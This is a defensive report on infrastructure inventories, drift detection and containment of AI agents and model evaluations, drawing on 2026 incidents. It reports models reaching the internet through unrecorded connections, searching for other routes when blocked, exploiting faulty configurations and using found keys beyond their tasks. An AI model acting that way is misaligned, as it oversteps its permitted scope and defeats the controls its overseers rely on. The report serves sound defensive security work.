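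Past use can also make a stale permission look necessary. If the booking company's agent has been reading the customer database to investigate wrong totals, a draft based on its activity would probably keep that access. Conversely, a permission that an agent uses every day could appear unused, because AWS's logs leave out data events such as reading a stored file by default, according to AWS's *CloudTrail concepts*.

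### Searching for unlisted machines

*B.O.D.Y* (2026) tested a system for identifying devices on a university's network, and it identified 530 of 541. The other 11 were cameras that staff had forgotten to enter in the asset registry, a rare example of omissions that were not introduced for an experiment. The paper presents the result as 98% accuracy, limited only by how carefully people register devices. But a search for omissions needs to find those unregistered devices.

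The cameras apparently appeared in a second list, which assigns network addresses. A device missing from both lists would not have been among the 541, so it could not have lowered the score. The system also uses stored records to identify devices it cannot reach, so a ghost entry could count as a success.

Network scanning does not depend on registration, but a quick scan can miss a lot. In *Orchestrated Vulnerability Management for Heterogeneous Networks* (2026), a fast first scan took up to 91% less time than a conventional one and covered 71% of the vulnerabilities, though this does not measure the share of machines it found. At best, a company could run about 11 fast scans in the time of one full scan and would notice new problems sooner. Repeating the fast scan would not make up for the checks it always skips, so the company would still need an occasional full scan or another source,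 such as the passive traffic monitoring that the researchers added.

Tests of isolation can miss unlisted machines, as audits that start from the inventory do. *How segmented is my network?* (2026) proposes picking 97 random pairs of machines from the inventory and testing whether each pair can connect. This estimates the share of connected pairs among listed machines to within about 10 percentage points, but it can also miss rare connections between those machines. A network of 500 listed machines has 124,750 possible pairs. If 50 of these had a connection that should not exist, a sample of 97 would have only about a 4% chance of including one. The method is therefore useful for measuring how open a network is overall, but not for showing that an agent's part of it is isolated.

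### Why planted drift is easier to find

Researchers plant drift because they can count what a tool misses only if they know all the drift that was there, and nobody has a full list of natural drift. But the way they plant it limits what the test can show. In the NSync experiment, the researchers made every change through Terraform, so every change was one that Terraform could describe. The log was also available and recent, and the average case had only about 10 infrastructure changes.

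Many of the errors that matter most for controlling agents do not fit these conditions. A supplier's built-in modem may leave no trace in a cloud log. An undocumented service may run on a server that the inventory lists correctly. A company may have forgotten an entire cloud account, along with its logs. In Irregular's tests, the developers stated in the prompts that the models were offline, and a tool that compared Terraform's files with the cloud would not have read those prompts.

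NSync's 97% and RIVA's 50% therefore measure success only on problems within the tools' reach, and don't show how much of a company's drift they would find. In a harder test, one team would hide various unlisted systems, including a second network connection and a program on an existing server, and another team would search without knowing how many there were or where. The systems they missed would then include ones that no log or tool covered.

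### Letting an agent rewrite the record

An agent that updates an inventory could make other agents safer, because people often fail to record their changes. But it also gains influence over those agents' limits, because a wrong edit to the inventory can loosen a control without the agent changing that control directly.

Suppose a coding agent opens an outbound path to finish a download, and a repair agent then adds the path to the configuration files because it assumes that every change should stay. The next comparison shows no drift, so the warning disappears. An unauthorised change can enter the official record this way without either agent being malicious or making a technical mistake.

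A repair agent may also delete the entries for machines that still exist if its login stops working and it concludes that they are gone. The company may then stop monitoring those machines. NSync's notes are supposed to include only lessons from successful repairs, but without an answer key the agent has to judge for itself whether a repair succeeded. A wrong lesson could affect later repairs to the same project.

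Drift is harder to detect and repair when several agents work at once. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Systems Foundation for Agentic Cloud Management*, describe one agent that tries to delete a server while another tries to delete and rebuild it. Whether the server exists at the end depends on the order of their requests. A repair agent that updated the inventory between those requests could record a state that lasted only a few seconds.

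Li and colleagues criticise tools such as NSync for acting only after the record has become wrong. Their system, CloudWeaver, checks each request against a shared map of the infrastructure before sending it to the cloud provider, and delays or refuses requests that conflict. This could prevent some drift, but the map is itself an inventory, and an error in it could affect every agent that uses the system. The published results are preliminary.

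The danger is much smaller if the repair agent can only propose changes. NSync edits configuration files and leaves the live infrastructure alone, so a company can require a person to approve each edit before it takes effect. For changes to outbound paths and permissions, the reviewer should see who made the original change and why, because an accurate record of a change does not show that anyone authorised it. Neither the agent that wrote the edits nor any agent whose limits depend on the record should be able to approve them.

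## Inventory practice: official guidance and what the evidence supports

Official advice on keeping an inventory is plentiful, but most of it concerns office networks or industrial sites and predates the AI incidents of 2026. Organisations that run AI agents can use much of this advice if they change some of the priorities.

### The August 2025 guide

*Foundations for OT Cybersecurity*, which CISA and eight partner agencies published in August 2025, divides inventory work into five steps. An organisation first decides who is responsible for the inventory, which sites and systems it covers, and what counts as an asset. Staff then find the assets by inspecting the site in person and surveying the network, and record the details of each one. Next, they classify the assets by importance or function, and group those with similar security needs into zones with controlled connections between them.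 They then put the data in a central, protected database. The last step is upkeep, from an asset's purchase to its disposal.

The upkeep rule requires staff to update the inventory whenever a device joins or leaves the system, even if they make the change under emergency authority. Because the rule covers only devices, it would not have applied on the night in March when the imaginary booking company's engineer opened the test server's outbound path. A company with agents should extend the rule to changes to firewall rules and permissions.

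The guide also ranks the details to record about each machine. Open ports and services are high priority, but the guide warns that this list is "extremely time consuming to develop and maintain" and suggests starting with machines that communicate outside the site's own network. The owner is medium priority, and the type of connection, such as cable or mobile network, is low priority. Both should rank higher where agents are involved, because the owner may have to approve an agent's actions and a mobile connection can be an unrecorded outbound path.

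The guide is voluntary and rests on expert judgement. CISA developed the sample classifications in eight working sessions with 33 participants from about 14 organisations, and reports no test of whether an inventory built this way is more accurate. Many organisations may not have started an inventory. IT Brew's *NCSC and CISA offer guidance* (2025) cites a survey in which only 42% of 620 IT and security practitioners said their organisation had an asset inventory programme, although some of the others may keep a list without calling it a programme.

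### Comparing the record with other sources

In September 2025 the NCSC and seven partner agencies published *Creating and maintaining a definitive view of your Operational Technology (OT) Architecture*, which CISA (2025) presented as building on the August guide. The September guidance recommends a "definitive record", meaning an accurate, continually updated view of a whole system, including how its parts connect. An organisation has to decide how it will collect, validate and maintain the information.

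To validate a document, staff check whether it is complete, whether it matches what the engineers know, whether it agrees with other sources, and when it was written. Comparing sources would have helped the booking company most, because its network logs contradicted its inventory. Relying on what the engineers know is a weaker check than it looks, because if the engineer who checks the document also wrote it, their agreement may only mean that they still believe the same mistake.

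When monitoring finds something missing from the documents, the NCSC wants staff to check whether anyone planned the change before they add it to the record. This is safer than treating every change as one to keep, as the repair tool NSync does. The NCSC also prefers passive monitoring to active scanning on industrial networks, because a scan can freeze or crash old equipment.

Every connection needs a recorded business case, central approval and a periodic review of whether it is still necessary. For outside connections, the guidance recommends one shared, secure export route instead of a separate route for each data flow. A shared route makes the inventory easier to keep and less critical, since a firewall on one route is simpler to check than firewalls on 40.

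A complete record would also be useful to an attacker, so the NCSC wants organisations to restrict who can read and change it. The same restrictions should apply to agents, because a coding agent rarely needs to read a record of the whole network, let alone change it.

### How often to look

NIST's control on inventories requires regular reviews but lets each organisation set the interval. Version 8 of the CIS controls calls for organisations to review the inventory at least twice a year, run an active discovery tool daily, and have a weekly process for dealing with unauthorised devices.

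CISA's *BOD 23-01*, a binding directive issued in October 2022, gave US civilian agencies until April 2023 to start searching their networks automatically every seven days. They must also start a scan for known weaknesses every 14 days and be able to start a search within 72 hours of a request from CISA. The 14-day rule covers only the start of a scan because scanning a large agency may take longer than 14 days.

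If a scan runs every seven days and misses nothing, a new machine will be absent from the inventory for 3.5 days on average. That delay may be tolerable for an office printer, but an agent that runs 1,000 times a day would complete about 3,500 runs in that time, and it could use the gap on any of them.

The directive excludes short-lived assets such as containers, which are lightweight, isolated environments for running a program. Agents often run in them. The exclusion makes sense for scanning, since a momentary weekly scan has about a 0.6% chance of detecting a container that exists for one hour. A company therefore needs a different kind of record for containers, such as a log of each one it creates and the template it used.

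CISA's accompanying guidance distinguishes discovery from management. A management tool lists the machines that somebody enrolled, and a machine can drop off that list if it is inactive. Discovery checks the network itself. The guidance also says that many isolated networks are "incorrectly considered air-gapped" (CISA, 2022). An air-gapped system is physically separate from every other network, so a system that connects to another connected system does not qualify. CISA wrote this almost four years before developers discovered that Irregular's supposedly offline tests had internet access.

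It is hard to say how much the directive has improved agencies' inventories. In its 2025 survey, about two years after the deadline, GAO still found hardware inventory problems at 16 of 23 agencies, but nobody has published a comparable figure from before the directive. CISA (2026) issued another directive in June 2026, which mainly sets priorities for fixing software weaknesses.

### Guidance written for AI agents

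The main official guidance on agents is *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, which the Australian Cyber Security Centre and five other agencies published in May 2026. The agencies advise organisations to deny access to unregistered agents and to compare the registry periodically with the agents that are running. This comparison would catch retired agents that are still registered. The agencies do not say how often to make it.

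They also recommend replacing permanent keys with credentials that expire when the job ends, and withdrawing extra rights as soon as the subtask that needed them is finished. The system should check an agent's permission at every request. If it checks only at startup, an agent that runs for two days can keep using access that somebody withdrew on the first morning.

The guidance advises organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and warns that methods for evaluating agent security are still immature. Its recommendations are based on expert judgement and illustrative scenarios, not trials.

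The Australian agency has also published *Securing AI testing environments*. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) sets out the practices the institute considers most urgent for developers, though AISI says it is not trying to make them mandatory.

### What Anthropic and Irregular changed

In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026), Anthropic admits that in its tests it had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. It now asks every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced safeguards to follow a set of practices, and says that it follows them itself.

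By default, a hacking test should run in an isolated environment without internet access, and the tester should verify this before every evaluation. An evaluation can include thousands of runs, so a connection opened halfway through could go unnoticed until the check before the next evaluation. Checking before every run would remove most of that delay, and automating the check would make this practical.

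Anthropic permits one outside connection, to the interface the test uses to communicate with the model. Many environments recorded as "offline" must therefore have at least one outbound path. An entry that lists this path and states that there are no others is more accurate than "offline" and gives the tester a specific claim to check.

Testers should also confirm that the task is possible, because an agent that cannot reach its intended target often looks for another way, as several models did in Irregular's tests. An unrecorded connection can therefore be more dangerous when the inventory lists a target as running but it is down.

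Anthropic wants prompts to state limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", instead of claims, such as "You do not have internet access". An instruction applies whatever the state of the network, so it avoids the risk of a false claim like the one in Irregular's tests. An instruction works only if the model obeys it, so it cannot replace the check.

Anthropic also made wider changes to its infrastructure. It reduced the number of human and automated accounts with standing access to customer data or to the files that contain its models, set its computing clusters to block all outbound traffic by default, and retired old configurations and shared services. Most of this work began in April, before anyone knew about the incidents. The work required moving about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and putting most new product features on hold.

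These measures did not prevent the incidents because, as Anthropic acknowledges, the work had missed evaluations, especially those run by other companies. Anthropic could have caught this omission at the first step of CISA's guide, deciding what the inventory includes.

The problem extended beyond Irregular. Anthropic searched transcripts of its own recent evaluations and found various faulty configurations that models had made use of, although none led to a breach of outside systems.

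Irregular plans to document the setup and assumptions of each test more clearly with its customers, which should reduce misunderstandings like the one that may have contributed to the incidents. It also plans to validate tests again before each run. This validation would mainly check for fictional names that match real domains, so a tester could complete it and still miss an open connection. Irregular has set up an internal team to challenge its assumptions about containment.

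### Keeping the record accurate

These recommendations follow two broad strategies, one of which is to keep the inventory accurate by searching for unlisted items, giving each entry an owner and setting end dates for entries or permissions.

Keeping an inventory accurate mainly takes staff time. If engineers make 20 changes a day and each takes ten minutes to investigate and record, that is more than three hours of work a day. Automatic discovery reduces this work but adds duplicates and false alarms that somebody has to sort out. It also reports no error when the scanner cannot detect a machine.

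Owners are easy to assign, but the records go out of date. If 15% of staff leave each year and nobody reassigns their entries, after three years about 39% of entries will name someone who has left. Assigning entries to a team or post as well as a person would slow this down. The owner must also be able to make decisions about the machine, or the name will not help much when a scan finds a problem.

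Unlike a reminder, an expiry date works even if everyone forgets about it. If the booking company had given its agent database access for 14 days, the access would have ended automatically. But an expiry date can also disable a safeguard. At Equifax, an expired certificate stopped the inspection of traffic, and nobody noticed for months. Expiry dates are therefore safest on access. Anything that a safeguard depends on needs a warning well before it expires and an alarm if it does.

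People may also renew access out of habit. A system that renews every permission automatically or with one click will soon have the same stale permissions as before, but with recent renewal dates.

### Relying on the record less

The other strategy is to design the agent's environment so that fewer inventory errors matter. Denying access by default, issuing short-lived credentials and regularly rebuilding environments from scratch all do this.

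Deny by default is slow and frustrating, because every new destination needs a request and some legitimate tasks will fail while they wait. Staff are then tempted to approve a broad exception, such as all traffic from the test server, and leave it in place. A company can measure this by counting its exceptions and checking how many the agent has used in the past month. The company also has to enforce the rule in its equipment, not only state it in policy, as the Raspberry Pi at JPL showed.

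Short-lived credentials need a service to issue them, and the agent stops working if that service fails. They protect well against forgotten keys. The key that the agent found at PocketOS would probably have been useless if it had expired soon after its original task. They protect much less against a role that is too broad, as the role behind Amazon's Kiro interruption seems to have been, because an agent can do great damage even with a key that lasts five minutes if the key allows the wrong action.

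Rebuilding an environment means deleting it and creating a new copy from a template, perhaps every night or before every run. Suppose the 20 unrecorded changes a day in the earlier example all happen inside an environment that the company rebuilds each night. The number of unrecorded changes peaks at 20, averages 10 and returns to zero with each rebuild. A perfect daily scan would achieve the same average, but a rebuild also removes changes that no scanner can detect.

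The template has to be right, though, because a rebuild restores any mistake in it. Rebuilding also doesn't change anything outside the environment, including the agent's account, the company's firewall and the supplier's equipment. The company has to keep valuable data elsewhere and know exactly what the tool will delete. DataTalks.Club lost its database because its operator was wrong about what the tool would delete.

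This second strategy is usually better for an agent's own environment. The booking company could confine its agent with one template, one role and a short list of permitted connections, and a person could check them all in an afternoon. An accurate inventory of everything the company owns would take far longer and never be finished. The company still needs that inventory for other purposes, such as finding unpatched machines and deciding whom to call after an incident.

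The evidence for the individual measures varies a good deal:

| Measure | Basis | Main weakness of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Regular discovery | Audits: three federal agencies found hardware they had not known about | The audits did not measure how much the tools missed |
| Named owners | Audit: over a third of JPL's open security waivers belonged to departed staff | Shows the problem, not that naming owners solves it |
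| Expiry dates and short-lived credentials | Measurements of internet services: rechecking ownership left far fewer outdated grants | The services differed in other ways, and none controlled agents |
| Removing unused permissions | Small trial: 15 of 16 working cloud functions still worked afterwards | Tested fixed programs, not agents that choose their own actions |
| Deny by default | Expert judgement, with support from incidents | No comparison of similar organisations with and without it |
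| Rebuilding from scratch | Expert judgement and simple calculation | No trial with agents |
| Checking isolation before a test | Incident lessons | No published figures on how many errors the checks catch |
| Limits phrased as instructions | Incident lessons | Clearer signs about what was real or permitted changed one model's behaviour much more than another's |

### Tests that need the internet

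Isolation can make a test less realistic. Irregular argues that real attackers use the internet, so a model tested without internet access may seem less capable than it is. A developer could then release a model that is more dangerous than the tests suggested. This is a serious objection because the test is meant to measure that danger.

AISI gave its agents internet access in the tests that led to its own incident. According to OpenAI, whose models were among those tested, the institute wanted the agents to find their own tools and work in conditions closer to a real attacker's. After the incident, AISI paused its highest-risk hacking tests. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (AISI, 2026) reports that the institute then tightened its controls on internet access, added live monitoring and reconsidered how it designs the tests. By 1 October it was able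 to resume most of the paused tests.

Anthropic does not rule out internet access either. It works with outside testers to decide whether they can reliably detect and stop a run in which a model goes beyond its permitted scope. That decision depends heavily on what counts as reliable, and Anthropic has not published a required detection rate.

Several security experts go further and say the most capable models may need a fully separate test environment, because ordinary network restrictions failed to contain OpenAI's agents (Alspach, 2026, *Frontier AI Testing Needs Stronger Isolation After OpenAI Hugging Face Hack*). They were responding to the Hugging Face incident, not to an inventory error. A true air gap would require running the model inside the test environment. A developer can do that, but an outside tester would need its own copy of the model.

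A tester can often put copies of software libraries and reference websites inside the test environment instead of giving a model full internet access. The model can then download tools without an outbound connection. Somebody has to build and update these copies, and they do not work for tests that depend on how live systems respond.

Another option is to run most tests offline and a few online. At an average risk of 1 in 10,000 per run, 10,000 online runs have about a 63% chance of at least one incident, while 100 have about a 1% chance. A person could also realistically watch 100 runs. The risk per run may be much higher with some models and tasks, so the 1% is only a rough guide, but running fewer tests online would still greatly reduce the risk.

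Accurate records are still worth keeping. If a test has internet access on purpose, the tester can record that in the inventory, state it in the prompt, list the permitted targets, and decide which filters to keep on. An accurate record did not prevent AISI's incident, but its staff could plan for the connection, which nobody could do for Irregular's tests.

### A pre-deployment check for the booking company

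The booking company could find all three of its discrepancies with a short check before it lets the agent work.

An engineer starts by listing what the agent should be able to reach, based on the task and not on the existing inventory. The agent needs the repository, the test server and, unless the company runs the language model itself, a connection to the model's provider. This connection is easy to forget because people rarely think of it as something the agent uses. The agent should not be able to reach anything else.

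The engineer then tests the list from the agent's position, using the same machine, account and tools, because the engineer's laptop may have quite different access. If the agent uses a tool that runs on another server, the engineer needs to test that server too, because the agent can act through it. The tests should be harmless, so the engineer uses an outside address the company owns, a dummy customer record and a plain text file with a distinctive name.

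| Test | Expected result | Actual result | Owner and decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fetch code from the repository | Works | Works | None needed |
| Contact the outside address from the test server | Blocked | Connects | The network engineer closes the path |
| Read the dummy record with the agent's account | Refused | Opens | The database manager removes the access |
| Leave the text file in the folder for finished versions | Stays there | Appears on the live website | The head of development shuts down the forgotten program |

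Each difference needs an owner with a deadline, and the agent should stay switched off until the owner has resolved it. The owner can change the system to match the list, or change the list if the access turns out to be necessary. A second person should approve any change to the list, since that is the easier way to make a warning disappear. In a related case at Anthropic, automated monitors correctly flagged some flawed model training environments, but human reviewers dismissed the warnings as false alarms, and the environments stayed in use longer than they should have.

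The last test in the table works only if the engineer thinks of using that folder. To find other undocumented services, the engineer should list every program running on the test server and ask who is responsible for each. A blocked connection is also limited evidence, because the firewall might block web traffic but allow other kinds. Reading the firewall's rules and the server's traffic logs would help check routes that the test did not try.

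The company should repeat the check after any change to the network, the agent's account or its tools. People sometimes fail to report changes, as the engineer did in March, so the check should also run on a schedule. The earlier agent, with 1,000 runs a day, has up to a 50% chance of using a new gap before a weekly check finds it. A daily check lowers this to about 10% at most, if somebody stops the agent as soon as the check finds the gap.

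Nobody appears to have run a trial of the whole check. It combines lessons from incidents with expert judgement, and the case is strongest for checking the outside connection, because an error there led to Irregular's incidents. The first check might take the booking company a day. Once an engineer has scripted the tests, repeating them should take minutes, so the check should be practical even for a testing firm with 48 hours to finish its work.
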